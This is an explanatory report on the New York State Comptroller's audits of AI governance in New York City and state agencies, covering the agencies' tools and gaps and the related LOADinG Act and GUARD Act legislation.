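# The New York State Comptroller's audits of how city and state agencies govern AI

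## The two audits, and what the first found in New York City

The New York State Comptroller is the state's elected chief fiscal officer, whose office audits both state and New York City agencies. The city also elects its own comptroller, who conducted neither of the audits described here. Thomas DiNapoli, the State Comptroller, has published two audits of AI governance, meaning the rules, roles, records and checks by which an organisation controls its use of artificial intelligence. The first, published in February 2023, covers New York City, and the second, published in April 2025, covers the state government.

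The 2023 audit examined New York City agencies, though readers often take it for a report on state agencies. The two audits are easy to confuse because State Comptroller DiNapoli issued both, and each sampled four agencies over a period starting in January 2019. The city audit ran to November 2022 and covered the New York City Police Department (NYPD), the Administration for Children's Services, the Department of Education and the Department of Buildings. The state audit ran to November 2024 and, according to the trade magazine Government Technology, covered the state's motor vehicles and transportation departments, its Office for the Aging, and the department that runs its prisons and supervises people on parole. DiNapoli reached much the same conclusion both times, that neither government had an effective framework for governing AI. In August 2026 his office also published a follow-up on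 the city's progress since the 2023 audit.

### What the Comptroller can and cannot do

The Comptroller's auditors examine an agency's records and practices, publish their findings and recommend changes. They cannot force the agency to adopt the recommendations, but they can return later and report its progress on each one.

How much this achieves varies a lot. NYPPL's *Audits of public entities issued by the New York State Comptroller* (2023), a post on a blog about public employment law, summarises a batch of audits that DiNapoli announced in the same month as the city AI audit. One follow-up concerned a state programme that pays for emergency home repairs for elderly people. About a year and a half after the original report, the housing agency had carried out four of the six recommendations and part of the other two. Another follow-up concerned Medicaid patients in hospice care. In December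 2020, auditors had identified about $50 million in overpayments, possible savings and questionable payments. Two years later, the state's Medicaid inspector general had still not recovered a material amount of the overpayments. Agencies could presumably take even longer to act on a finding with no dollar figure, such as the lack of an AI policy.

Auditors look for policies rather than simply checking whether the algorithms work, mostly because they cannot judge whether a particular face match was correct or a particular child was really in danger. They can check whether the agency wrote down what the tool is for, keeps a list of its tools, and tested them against a standard it had set beforehand. An agency that has done none of this cannot know whether its tools work either. This is an ordinary audit method. In the same batch of audits, DiNapoli's staff faulted the city's transit agencies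 for having no inventory system for vehicle parts, so parts went missing or nobody could trace them to a vehicle.

In the findings below, a missing policy is evidence of risk but not evidence that a tool has harmed anyone.

### The city's rules before the audit

In 2019 New York City Mayor Bill de Blasio signed Executive Order 50, which created an "algorithms management and policy officer" and called for policies on the ethical use of algorithmic tools. In the 25 months the order was in force, the city built a system for reporting tools but wrote no policies on their fair and responsible use and set up no way to handle complaints, according to *State comptroller*, a City & State news report on the audit.

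Mayor Eric Adams then abolished the post. His Executive Order 3 of January 2022 created the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) and made it responsible for overseeing AI. Adams also merged the jobs of chief technology officer and commissioner of the old information technology department, and the holder began reporting directly to him. City & State (2026) noted that under his successor, Zohran Mamdani, the head of OTI reports to a deputy mayor instead.

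The reporting duty survived the reorganisation because the City Council put it into law. Local Law 35 (OTI dates it to 2021, other accounts to 2022) requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's latest list under the law, breaks the legal definition into three conditions, all of which a tool must meet to be listed. The tool must use machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method, it must make or help to make decisions about policies and their implementation, and those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests.

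The auditors' central complaint was that agencies had to disclose some of their AI, but nobody had told them how to use it. They wrote that "NYC does not have an effective AI governance framework" and called what the agencies had instead "ad hoc and incomplete".

### How 23 tools became 16

Even the disclosure was patchy. For 2020, agencies reported a combined 23 algorithmic tools to the city. The city's public report contained 16.

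Some of the difference arose because the city left out tools that the Department of Probation had reported as asked. The city advised that those tools did not need to be disclosed. City & State did not say how many of the missing seven were Probation's, or why the city thought they could be left out.

The 23 was never a full count. The auditors found that agencies could avoid disclosing tools that were in pilot phases or "in production". Neither figure includes unreported tools such as Teach to One 360, which uses AI to draw up personalised lesson plans for students. They found that the Department of Education was using it and had not told the city.

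A tool could therefore be missing from the published report because the reporting rules exempted it, the agency did not report it, or the city removed it before publication. Comparing the agencies' submissions with the published report would reveal only the removals. To find the other omissions, auditors have to go into the agencies and ask, as DiNapoli's staff did at four of them. The count of sixteen was a minimum, and the true number was unknown.

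### Police, buildings, schools and children's services

None of the four agencies had a formal policy on the intended use and outcomes of its AI tools, and none kept a formal inventory of the tools it used or was developing. The agencies differed a good deal in other ways.

The NYPD uses facial recognition to identify unknown people, and it told the auditors that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had evaluated its tool. The auditors found no evidence that the department had reviewed the evaluation or decided what level of accuracy it would accept. The second failure is more serious because, without a minimum level of accuracy, no test result could count as a fail. Only the police can set that minimum, since an outside laboratory can measure how often a system gets a face wrong but can't decide how many errors are acceptable when a result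 may point detectives at an innocent person.

*State Audit Recommends Stronger Oversight of NYC's Artificial Intelligence Programs*, an article in the local newspaper The Forum, reports that the NYPD acknowledges in its policy the potential for bias in facial recognition, particularly for people other than white men. But the guidelines are part of the department's general surveillance rules and do not address some of the risks specific to AI. The NYPD has long defended facial recognition by saying that it only assists investigators and is used alongside human analysis. That offers some reassurance, but how much depends on how far the people doing the analysis trust the software, and it is hard to know how far they should without an accuracy standard.

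Officials at the Department of Buildings said they had no AI policies because they used no AI. However, buildings over six storeys need a facade inspection every five years, and the department allows the inspectors to use AI tools to spot defects, in addition to any hands-on examination the rules require. It does not ask inspectors to report whether they use them. When the auditors raised this, the department answered that it did not believe overseeing the inspectors' AI was its responsibility.

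In the department's defense, the hands-on examination remains compulsory, so the software is in principle an additional check. But the department relies on these inspections to keep masonry from falling on pedestrians. If inspectors began to rely on a tool that missed a certain kind of crack, the department would have no record of who had used it or on which buildings. The case also exposes a weakness in any system that relies on agencies to report what AI they use, because the Department of Buildings could truthfully answer "none" even if inspectors were using it.

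The Department of Education did not require an assessment of its AI tools. Besides the lesson planner, these included software that analyses recordings of classroom talk to help teachers communicate better. The stakes are lower than in policing, but somebody still ought to check whether the software works equally well for every child's accent.

Children's services did best of the four agencies. It uses a model, which the auditors called the Severe Harm Predictive Model, to choose which investigations of suspected child abuse get an extra quality review. The agency had removed certain racial and ethnic data from the model to reduce the risk of bias. It had internal guidelines specific to AI, was preparing a more formal policy, and was the only one of the four to keep an inventory of the data sets behind its tools.

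The city's latest list describes what is evidently the same model. Ten days into an investigation, the model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the following 24 months. The agency gives each investigation the score of its highest-risk child. Reviewers have time for about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year, and they review those with the highest scores. The agency says that it uses the tool to choose cases for review, but not to make decisions about services or interventions for a family, and that neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. It trained the model on about 815,000 observations from closed investigations and tested it on another 205,000.

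This is the sort of record the auditors wanted from every agency, but it does not show whether the model is fair. The model's inputs are a family's past dealings with the child welfare system, such as earlier investigations and time in foster care. If the system has investigated Black families more readily in the past, that history stays in the data even after the agency deletes the column for race. Checking whether the model is fair would require comparing its errors across groups.

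Outside critics focused more on harm than on record-keeping. Albert Fox Cahn, who directed the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told City & State that the city's AI had been "discriminating against communities of color for years" and that the dangers included wrongful arrests and the loss of parental rights. The audit supports him on the lack of safeguards, but the agencies' thin records make it hard to tell whether particular tools discriminate.

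### The recommendations and the city's reply

DiNapoli made three recommendations, all to OTI. The first was to adopt a single framework for governing AI across agencies, including an assessment of the risk each tool poses. The second was to review the policies left over from the abolished position of algorithms officer and identify the gaps. The third was to put policies in place to fill those gaps.

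City Hall replied that much of the audit concerned "the prior administration and a different government structure", and that combining the technology agencies under OTI had put the city in a strong position. It was also hiring a director of AI and machine learning. The point about timing is partly fair, since Adams had been mayor for only about the last eleven months of the nearly four-year audit period. But his administration abolished the officer's position before the policies existed, and OTI, which inherited the job, had not finished them when the audit came out.

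The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) later published an AI Action Plan, in October 2023. The plan had 37 actions across seven initiatives, according to OTI's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025).

### The follow-up of August 2026

In a follow-up dated August 27, 2026, three and a half years after the audit, DiNapoli's office rated all three recommendations "partially implemented" as of April, according to the trade news site Smart Cities Dive.

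The city had developed definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images), convened a citywide steering committee and begun a process for assessing risk. But it lacked most of the rules that would bind agencies. OTI still had no requirements for approving AI tools, no procedures for ensuring data quality or for monitoring accuracy and bias, and no definition of acceptable use. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) highlighted a recurring concern that agencies went through risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and that the city still depended on them to report their own tools. The city also had no formal process for complaints from the public, although de Blasio's order had called for one in 2019.

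An approval requirement might have spared the city the embarrassment of the Adams administration's MyCity chatbot, which advised business owners to break the law, among other failings. Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable," put its cost at $500,000, and has since scrapped it.

OTI said it was reviewing the recommendations and pointed out that its March report under Local Law 35 had documented a record number of tools. The report listed 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025, up from 55 the year before and, as Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) also noted, from 31 at 11 agencies in 2022. The auditors had said that the inventory was incomplete, and the increase does not show that this has been fixed, because a longer list may mean fuller reporting or just more AI. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 39 reported no tools, including Buildings and Probation, and the count does not distinguish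 agencies that have none from those that decided theirs did not qualify.

Agencies seem to read the definition differently. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found at least one agency and four mayoral offices on the list for using ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and brainstorming interview questions. An email draft seems unlikely to materially affect anyone's rights, and some staff at the other agencies probably draft emails this way too.

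The City Council, meanwhile, had lost patience with voluntary arrangements. On November 25, 2025, it passed a package of bills known as the GUARD Act, which applies to city agencies and is separate from the LOADinG Act, the state's law on automated decision-making in government. City & State (2025) counted it as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own use of AI. The main bill, which passed 48 to 0, creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. *NYC Council Introduction 199* (New York City Council, 2024) directs the office to assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, take complaints and questions from the public, and carry out corrective action. Companion bills require the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed and to set basic standards for AI that affects the public (New York City Council, 2025).

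On paper, this covers most of what DiNapoli found missing, and it includes the power of corrective action, which he does not have. The city was due to set up the office by June 2026 and budgeted $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State could find no sign of the office. City Hall said that month that the office was moving ahead, but by the follow-up in late August it had announced nothing more about the office's work or plans.

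## What the 2025 audit found in state agencies

DiNapoli released the state audit on April 3, 2025. His auditors examined the AI rules that the state's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) had set for all state agencies, and how four agencies used AI. ITS issued those rules, called the AI Policy, in January 2024, so agencies had no statewide AI policy for about five of the nearly six years the audit covered. The late start excuses some of what the auditors found, but not all of it, because the policy applied to existing systems as well as new ones.

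### What the AI Policy required

The original eight-page version, the New York State Office of Information Technology Services' *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), covers AI systems that could "directly impact the public". It defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people have given it. The definition expressly includes computer vision (software that extracts information from images), but it leaves out basic calculations and simple if-then automation.

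An agency's leaders had to approve each new system. The agency had to assess the system's risks and name an "information owner" to check periodically that its outputs were still reliable, safe and fair. Staff had to make the final decision on anything that affected the public. If people dealt with the AI directly, for instance through a chatbot, the agency was supposed to tell them so.

An agency that did everything the policy required would have satisfied the auditors on most points, but the policy gave little guidance on how to do it. ITS mostly referred agencies to a general federal framework from NIST for the details of a risk assessment. It did not prescribe a particular test, a schedule for repeating one, or an error rate at which an agency should stop using a system. DiNapoli called this a major problem, the news channel Bay News 9 reported, because it left each agency to decide for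 itself what counted as responsible use.

Only two sentences of the policy dealt with managing bias, according to Government Technology. One calls for agencies to use AI fairly and equitably, in line with existing law. The other reads, in full, "Systemic, computational, and human biases should be identified and remediated," and does not assign the job to anyone. The auditors complained that the policy did not cover the data used to set up a system or the monitoring of a running system for fairness. The complaint about monitoring is a little harsh, since the information owner's periodic check was supposed to include fairness, but the owner had no method or deadline and could put the check off indefinitely.

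The auditors also found the guidance on confidential information conflicting and confusing, according to DiNapoli's announcement, reproduced in NYPPL's *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a series* (2025). The announcement did not identify the conflicting passages. One section of the policy anticipates that agencies will put personal or confidential information into AI systems, with suitable safeguards. The appendix lists this as unacceptable if the system learns from the information or might disclose it to the wrong person. An agency can reconcile the two only if it knows what the vendor's system does with the data, and agencies did not always know this.

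### How ITS learned which systems agencies had

The policy made ITS responsible for an inventory of the state's AI systems. Agencies had to report their systems within 180 days of receiving instructions from ITS, so they had no deadline until ITS sent the instructions. More than a year after issuing the policy, ITS had no inventory and was still working out how to create one.

ITS officials told the auditors that, in the meantime, they learned of an AI system when an agency asked to buy one or came to them for support. This could work reasonably well for new purchases if the agency recognised the product as AI. It would tend to miss systems bought before the policy existed, free tools, and AI features that a vendor added to software the agency already had.

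ITS could not check compliance either. Route Fifty's *States explore uneven approaches to AI regulations* reported that ITS officials said agencies were responsible for their own reviews, risk assessments and reporting, and that the auditors found "no mechanism" for making sure agencies did these properly, or at all. ITS could have asked for a copy of each assessment, even though there is a case for leaving the assessments themselves to agencies, which know their own programmes better than a technology office does.

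*New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that the audit also criticised "non-existent training" and predicted that the inventory would not identify all of the state's AI.

### The Office for the Aging's companion robot

The Office for the Aging gives isolated older people a tabletop robot called ElliQ, which resembles a desk lamp. It starts conversations, remembers what its user tells it, plays games and gives medication reminders. The agency began piloting it in 2022. By September 2023, the agency had placed more than 300 of a planned 834 robots, according to *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023).

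The agency told the auditors that it had not known about the AI Policy at first and that the policy did not apply to the ElliQ robot. The auditors disagreed. ElliQ talks with older people and reminds them to take their pills, and it seems well within the policy's scope, which includes software that processes human language and has a rule specifically about chatbots. The agency's doubt is understandable, because most of the policy's examples of affecting the public involve decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a job, which ElliQ does not make.

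The policy called for agency staff to oversee the system, but in practice the only person overseeing each robot was its user, whom the policy was meant to protect. Officials said that the quality of the conversations was open to interpretation and that the vendor was responsible for keeping the robot's responses accurate and appropriate. The contract did not give the vendor that duty, and the agency did not review the responses itself.

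The agency did have evidence that people liked the robot. It gave the auditors satisfaction surveys reporting a 95% reduction in loneliness among users in 2023. But Fry, citing the agency's acting director, Greg Olsen, reported that 95% of users had noticed a reduction, which could be a small one. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) gives the sample as 107 people who had had the robot for at least 30 days. The paper's co-authors include the chief executive of the robot's maker, Intuition Robotics.

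There are several reasons to discount the figure. The 30-day minimum excludes anyone who gave up on the robot sooner. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these people would have felt better without the robot. The company also had the robot ask the survey questions itself, which must make it harder to answer that the robot has not helped. In a wider survey of ElliQ users in several programmes, 173 of the 278 people approached responded, and they had used the robot on more days than those who did not respond. Eighty percent of respondents said they felt less lonely when it was with them. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge the risk of response bias and call for randomised trials.

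I would not dismiss the surveys altogether, since loneliness is a feeling and asking people about it is the obvious way to measure it.

But the auditors wanted to know whether the robot's responses are accurate, and a satisfaction survey cannot show that. A user could be satisfied with a robot that gives bad advice about medication.

The other concern was the data. The agency said the developers owned both the recordings and the data on the robot's performance, and its officials did not know whether the vendor could use them to build or improve other systems. In DiNapoli (2025), in *New York State needs better oversight of government Artificial Intelligence [AI] systems*, an opinion article, the Comptroller warned that the agency might be unable to have the data deleted, and that the vendor could train new models on it or sell it without the agency's consent.

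The company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, told Fry in 2023 that it did not sell user data and shared only what users agreed to share. Broadbent and colleagues wrote that the company collected all usage and interaction data for research and product improvements, and that users consented to this through its terms of service. They had therefore already published part of the answer that officials lacked. The company may well keep its word, but the agency would be in a stronger position if the contract required it to. One user Fry interviewed, an 84-year-old widow who said she loved her robot, took the precaution of not telling it anything too personal.

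### Prison phone calls

The Department of Corrections and Community Supervision uses voice recognition software called Investigator Pro to monitor prisoners' phone calls. Each prisoner has a personal identification number (PIN) and may call only people on an approved list. The software is meant to catch prisoners who get around their list by using someone else's PIN.

The Intercept (2019) described how it works. A prisoner repeats a series of phrases into the phone, and the software turns them into a "voice print", a computer model of features such as pitch. It compares the voice on later calls with the voice print for the PIN, scores the likelihood of a match, and can flag suspicious calls for investigators. About 92% of the state's nearly 50,000 prisoners had enrolled by then. One former prisoner said staff gave him a choice between enrolling and losing phone access.

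The corrections department had better control of its data than the Office for the Aging did. It owns the recordings, and its contract bars the vendor from using or sharing the information without the department's consent. But the department had no plan for managing AI risks, and the contract did not mention reducing bias. The vendor explained to the auditors how it limited bias in the software, but nobody could tell whether this worked because the department did not measure the error rate.

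The software can wrongly flag a prisoner who is using his own PIN, or miss one who is using somebody else's. A false flag could lead to an investigation of someone who has done nothing wrong. Figures from the vendor's 2017 proposal, as reported by The Intercept, work out to about 21 million calls a year. If the software wrongly flagged only one call in a thousand (an invented rate, since nobody had measured the real one), that would be about 21,000 false alarms annually.

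Frustratingly, the department was already doing most of the work needed to evaluate the software. In WRGB's *Comptroller*, a report by an Albany television station, Deputy Comptroller Tina Kim said that staff checked the software's identifications but did not keep the data needed to tell whether it was unfairly picking out one group. Recording the result of each check would have given the department a count of false flags and a way to compare groups. To find the calls that the software missed, it would also have needed to check a sample of calls that raised no flag.

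### Facial recognition at the Department of Motor Vehicles

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) compares driver's licence photographs to catch people who apply under more than one identity. WRGB reported that it began doing so in 2008, while Biometric Update gave the year as 2010. Biometric Update also reported that police had arrested more than 3,600 people for holding more than one licence since the software was introduced.

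Kim said that the DMV probably had the best AI programme of the four agencies. It had written policies for assessing AI risks, a governance committee and a requirement for periodic reviews, but no specific procedures to make sure that staff followed the policies. It had also written its own definition of AI and decided that its facial recognition software, which can lead to someone's arrest, did not meet that definition, so it did not apply its AI controls to the software.

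The DMV had not consulted ITS about this, and its position is hard to defend under the text of the AI Policy. An agency may adopt its own policy, but that policy must include everything in the state's, and the stricter one applies where the two conflict. An agency therefore cannot avoid the state's rules by defining AI more narrowly. Software that examines photographs and recommends possible matches for staff to look into is a clear example of computer vision. If the DMV thought the rules were unworkable for such an old system, it could have asked ITS for an exception.

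However, DiNapoli overstated the case in his opinion article. He wrote that an unnamed agency "said it wasn't using AI" because it did not regard facial recognition as AI. The DMV had given his auditors a list of other AI systems it was using or developing.

### The Department of Transportation's uncertain case

At the Department of Transportation, the auditors did not have enough information to determine whether the system they reviewed was AI. The vendor said the product used AI for other clients, but not as set up for the department. Kim said the auditors recommended that the department discuss the question with ITS.

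This problem is harder to fix than the DMV's because a better definition of AI would not solve it. If the same product can run with or without AI, an agency cannot classify it by name and has to rely on the vendor to explain how it works and report any later changes. The department was also piloting three systems that it did consider AI. Its AI working group first met in June 2024 and had not issued any formal policies by the time of the audit.

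### How the agencies compared

| Agency | Own AI policy | AI inventory | Periodic reviews for accuracy and bias | Staff training on inaccuracy and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office for the Aging | No | No | No | No |
| Corrections | No | No | No | No |
| Motor Vehicles | Yes, but without procedures to enforce it | Informal list | Required, but not done | No |
| Transportation | No, only a working group | Informal list | No | No |

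The announcement shows that the DMV had some in-house policies, although Government Technology reported that all four agencies lacked them. The agencies had trained staff to operate their systems, but not to recognise that the systems might be inaccurate or biased. This is a serious gap because the state relies on human oversight as its main safeguard, and employees who do not expect the software to be wrong are less likely to overrule it.

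New York has roughly 100 state agencies, and DiNapoli's announcement did not explain how his auditors chose these four. We therefore cannot infer from the results what proportion of agencies have an AI policy, or whether the other agencies are better or worse. If the auditors picked agencies with prominent AI tools, the rest might have less AI to govern, or might have given its governance less thought. The findings about ITS depend less on the sample. The state had no inventory regardless of which agencies the auditors visited, and even one agency that had not heard of the AI Policy shows that ITS failed to reach every agency.

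### The recommendations and the replies

The audit made seven recommendations, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025), a local news report. DiNapoli wanted ITS to expand its policy with guidance on adopting AI, work with agencies on using AI responsibly, and provide training. He wanted the agencies to set up their own governance structures and policies and to coordinate with ITS. He also wanted the DMV to review its facial recognition system with ITS and determine whether the system complied with the AI Policy.

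In the recommendations he publicised, the Comptroller called for ITS to help agencies more than check on them, although one of his main findings was that nobody was checking on them. He proposed to fill that gap with a law requiring regular independent audits.

ITS said it was reviewing the recommendations, considering improvements and preparing training materials. It had appointed Shreya Amin as the state's first chief AI officer a month earlier, and a spokesman told Government Technology that she was already working on a stronger governance framework. According to Zou, ITS had also revised the AI Policy in March 2025 in response to the auditors' findings, shortly before the audit came out.

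The Office for the Aging, the corrections department and the Department of Transportation generally agreed with the recommendations and said they would act on them. The DMV accepted the recommendations but disputed most of the findings. It told the auditors that it had procedures for testing its "Document AI" system and documented policies for training it and monitoring its accuracy. For that system, at least, this may be a fair answer to the criticism that the DMV had no specific procedures. The DMV still maintained that its facial recognition software was not AI, but agreed to review it with ITS.

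## How the findings entered the LOADinG Act debate

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the LOADinG Act on December 21, 2024, more than three months before DiNapoli released his state audit, so the audit could only affect what happened to the Act afterwards. Legislators have changed the law three times since then. Twice, before agencies had to comply, they repealed the rules that would have done most to fix the problems the auditors found.

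### The city audit and the original bill

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Queens Democrat who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, introduced the bill on June 5, 2023, four months after the city audit. The audit could have influenced the bill, but her published arguments suggest other reasons for it. She noted that state agencies already used automated decision-making to issue driver's licences, award benefits, process applications for low-income housing and review taxes (Koprowski, 2024, *Legislators Limit Use of AI in Automatic Renewal of Driver's Licenses*).

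Gonzalez and Mario Cilento, president of the New York State AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, made a longer case in October 2024 in *LOADinG Act will ensure the state uses AI responsibly*. They cited errors in the benefits systems that Deloitte supplies to 25 states. They also cited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, which the news organisation ProPublica found to be racially biased. They did not mention the city audit, even though police facial recognition with no accuracy standard would have been an obvious local example.

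DiNapoli wanted the city to write rules for using AI, whereas the original bill, the New York State Senate's *LOADinG Act* (2023), would have banned state agencies from using automated decision-making to deliver public services, or in anything affecting people's legal rights, unless a law specifically authorised it. This requirement presumably explains the "legislative oversight" in the bill's full title, the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act. Legislators later dropped the requirement but kept the name, so Gonzalez and Cilento had to explain that the act "does not require legislative oversight" of these tools.

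### What the original Act required

Plural Policy's *S 7543* (2023), a bill-tracking page, records that both houses passed the bill on June 6, 2024. The text the State Senate passed covered software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI to "automate, support, or replace human decision-making", with exceptions for tools such as spreadsheets and spellcheckers. Because software did not have to be AI to qualify, the DMV could not have avoided these rules by arguing that facial recognition was not AI.

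An agency could not use or buy such a system for public benefits, or for anything with a material impact on people's rights, safety or welfare, without "meaningful human review". The reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to change or reject its decisions.

The agency also had to carry out an impact assessment before using the system, at least every two years afterwards, and before any change that might alter the system's results. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, design and training data, and how it used and stored personal data. It also had to test for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and foreseeable misuse. If the assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system. It had to send each assessment to the governor and legislative leaders 30 days before using the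 system, and publish it with any redactions needed for privacy, security or fraud prevention. Agencies had a year to give the legislature a one-off list of their existing systems and vendors.

The remaining provisions protected jobs. An agency's use of automated systems could not take away employees' positions, reduce their hours or pay, or transfer their existing duties to a machine, nor any future duties of a kind they ordinarily perform. Gonzalez added these provisions on June 3, 2024, three days before the vote, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history of the law by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

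Most of these provisions correspond to something that the auditors later found missing, as does the inventory that legislators added in 2025.

| Provision | What the state audit found | Still in the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition that covers software whether or not it is AI | The DMV decided that its facial recognition software was not AI | Only for tools used in employment decisions |
| Tests for accuracy and bias, repeated every two years | None of the four agencies did periodic reviews for accuracy and bias | No |
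| Trained reviewers who can overrule the system | No agency trained its staff to recognise inaccuracy or bias | No |
| Written account of how the system uses personal data | The Office for the Aging did not know what its robot's vendor could do with the data | No |
| Assessments sent to state leaders and published | ITS had no way of making sure that agencies did their assessments | No |
| Statewide AI inventory, added in February 2025 | ITS had no inventory | Yes |
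| Job protections | No corresponding finding | Yes, until July 2028 |

Legislators wrote most of the Act first, so the close match is not evidence that the auditors influenced it. Testing a system and keeping someone in charge of it are standard remedies, so the auditors and the legislators could easily have arrived at them independently. Like the ITS policy, the Act set no error rate at which an agency had to stop using a system. But it required agencies to publish their assessments, so anyone could have seen which assessments were missing.

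### Why the governor wanted changes

The most detailed objections came from former state tax department officials, whom Williams (2024) interviewed for *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations* a month before Hochul signed the bill. The department uses automated rules to process returns, issue refunds and choose whom to audit. Its predictive system, in use since 2003, and its other fraud tools helped it stop more than $400 million in incorrect refunds in 2013.

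Argi O'Leary, a former deputy commissioner, objected to the 30-day wait. If the department discovered a new fraud scheme during the filing season, it would have to assess the change to its rules and then wait a month before using it. In the meantime it could either stop processing returns or knowingly pay fraudsters. This is a good objection, because the Act let agencies redact the details of fraud tools but gave them no way to change those tools quickly.

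She also objected that it would be "unworkable" to have a person review each result before the department acted on it. The Act did not clearly require this. It called for people to review and control the "process". Bill Comiskey, another former deputy commissioner, told Williams that employees already had the final say over whether to issue a tax assessment, but he still considered the bill "overkill".

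Adam Thimmesch, a tax professor, argued that a system trained on past human decisions will inherit some of their bias but might still be fairer than the people it replaces. The Act's rule on stopping biased systems made no allowance for this, so an agency might have had to give up a system and return to more biased human decisions.

Patrick Lyons, legislative director of the Public Employees Federation, a union of state professional staff, replied that it was easier to fix a discriminatory system before an agency started using it. He is surely right, and legislators could have kept the assessments while exempting urgent changes to fraud rules. Other systems, such as companion robots, don't need urgent updates. Michelle Merola, a lawyer, suggested exempting some tax operations if taxpayers could appeal the results.

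Hochul's own explanation was less detailed. In a statement quoted by Justin (2024) in *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI*, she wrote that changes were needed to ensure the state regulated automated systems "appropriately". She mentioned clarifying the disclosure rules and protecting workers' rights under union contracts, but did not say that the impact assessments would be removed. The same article said agencies would have to publish the assessments every two years.

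### The February 2025 amendment

New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon revise it, on terms already agreed, through a second law called a "chapter amendment". The Manhattan Institute says Hochul has done this with about one in seven of the bills sent to her, roughly twice her predecessor's rate. The public can read both laws but has no record of the negotiations over the changes.

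Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025) on February 14, 2025, according to the legal newsletter Byte Back. The amendment repealed the human review rules, the impact assessments and the one-off list for the legislature. It also repealed the section that gave the LOADinG Act its name, although the name is still in use. According to the Manhattan Institute's summary, Gonzalez wrote in a memorandum that the amendment was meant to streamline the law and address concerns that parts of it were unnecessarily burdensome.

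In place of these rules, the amendment required ITS to publish an annual inventory of state agencies' AI systems. Agencies also had to list any automated tools they used for employment decisions, such as hiring and promotion. The amendment moved the job protections to the Civil Service Law, set them to expire on July 1, 2028, and dropped the ban on transferring future duties.

Legislators ordered an inventory seven weeks before DiNapoli announced that the state did not have one. The auditors might have had some influence, since ITS knew about their findings early enough to revise its policy in March. But ITS had promised an inventory in January 2024, and the amendment mostly made that promise a legal duty with an annual deadline.

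A New York State Senate notice about the vote described the amended bill as the first of its kind to protect state employees from displacement by AI. It mentioned the new inventory but not the repealed assessments. About ten weeks later, Gonzalez introduced a bill to bring the assessments back.

### The extension bill

Gonzalez introduced that bill, S7599, on April 23, 2025, 20 days after the audit came out. The text the New York State Senate printed that day repeated the 2024 Act's rules on human review and impact assessments almost word for word. The main change extended those rules beyond state agencies to local governments, school districts and public universities. The bill did not include the central guidance or training that DiNapoli had recommended. The audit may have encouraged Gonzalez to try again or helped her find votes, but it was not the source of the bill's provisions.

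Extending the rules to cities would also have addressed the 2023 audit's findings, for example by requiring the NYPD to test its facial recognition for accuracy and bias.

The bill changed considerably before it passed. The version the New York State Senate approved in June replaced the ban on agencies using or buying systems without human review with a requirement to publish annual lists of their automated tools. It kept the impact assessments, which a person responsible for human review had to sign, and added a second statewide inventory and job protections for school and university staff.

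The Senate passed the bill without discussing it or the audit. The New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2025) shows that on June 12 the clerk read out the bill's number and its last section, called the roll and announced a vote of 58 to 1. The only opponent, Senator Mark Walczyk, also cast the sole vote against at least six other bills that day, so his vote is weak evidence of his views on AI. The Assembly passed the bill on June 16 and Hochul signed it on December 19, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025).

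The clearest link between the audit and the legislation comes from Gonzalez's committee. The New York State Senate's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) introduces its summary of S7599C, the final version of the bill, by citing "a recent report by the Office of the State Comptroller". According to the summary, the Comptroller's report found that state agencies lacked "consistency and coherence" in identifying and managing their uses of AI. The summary then lists the inventory and the impact assessments among the bill's requirements.

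This shows that the bill's sponsor thought the audit was a good argument for it. But the committee dated its report January 5, 2026, more than two weeks after Hochul signed the bill, and did not say in it that the audit prompted the bill or changed anyone's vote. Most of the provisions were older than the audit, so Gonzalez most likely already wanted the bill, and the audit gave her new evidence that the state needed it.

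### DiNapoli's call for independent audits

In his opinion article of May 28, 2025, the day before S7599 cleared its first committee vote, DiNapoli welcomed the February amendment as a law "requiring state agencies to disclose the AI tools they use". This slightly overstated the agencies' duty, since they had to publish only the tools they used for employment decisions, while ITS was responsible for the wider inventory. He did not mention that the same amendment had repealed mandatory testing for accuracy and bias, or that a bill to restore it was before the Senate. The omission is strange because his main complaint in the article was that agencies had no specific procedures for such tests.

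He called instead for regular, independent audits of whether agencies were meeting standards. He also wanted someone other than the vendor to test the systems, and said his own office would examine whether agencies' AI worked and whether vendors followed the rules.

The article did not name a bill. The Senate committee's summaries of the bills it advanced in 2025 do not describe one that would require such audits, though a legislator could have introduced one that went to another committee or never advanced. The closest was a bill, which only the Senate passed, to establish in law a chief AI officer responsible for statewide AI policy.

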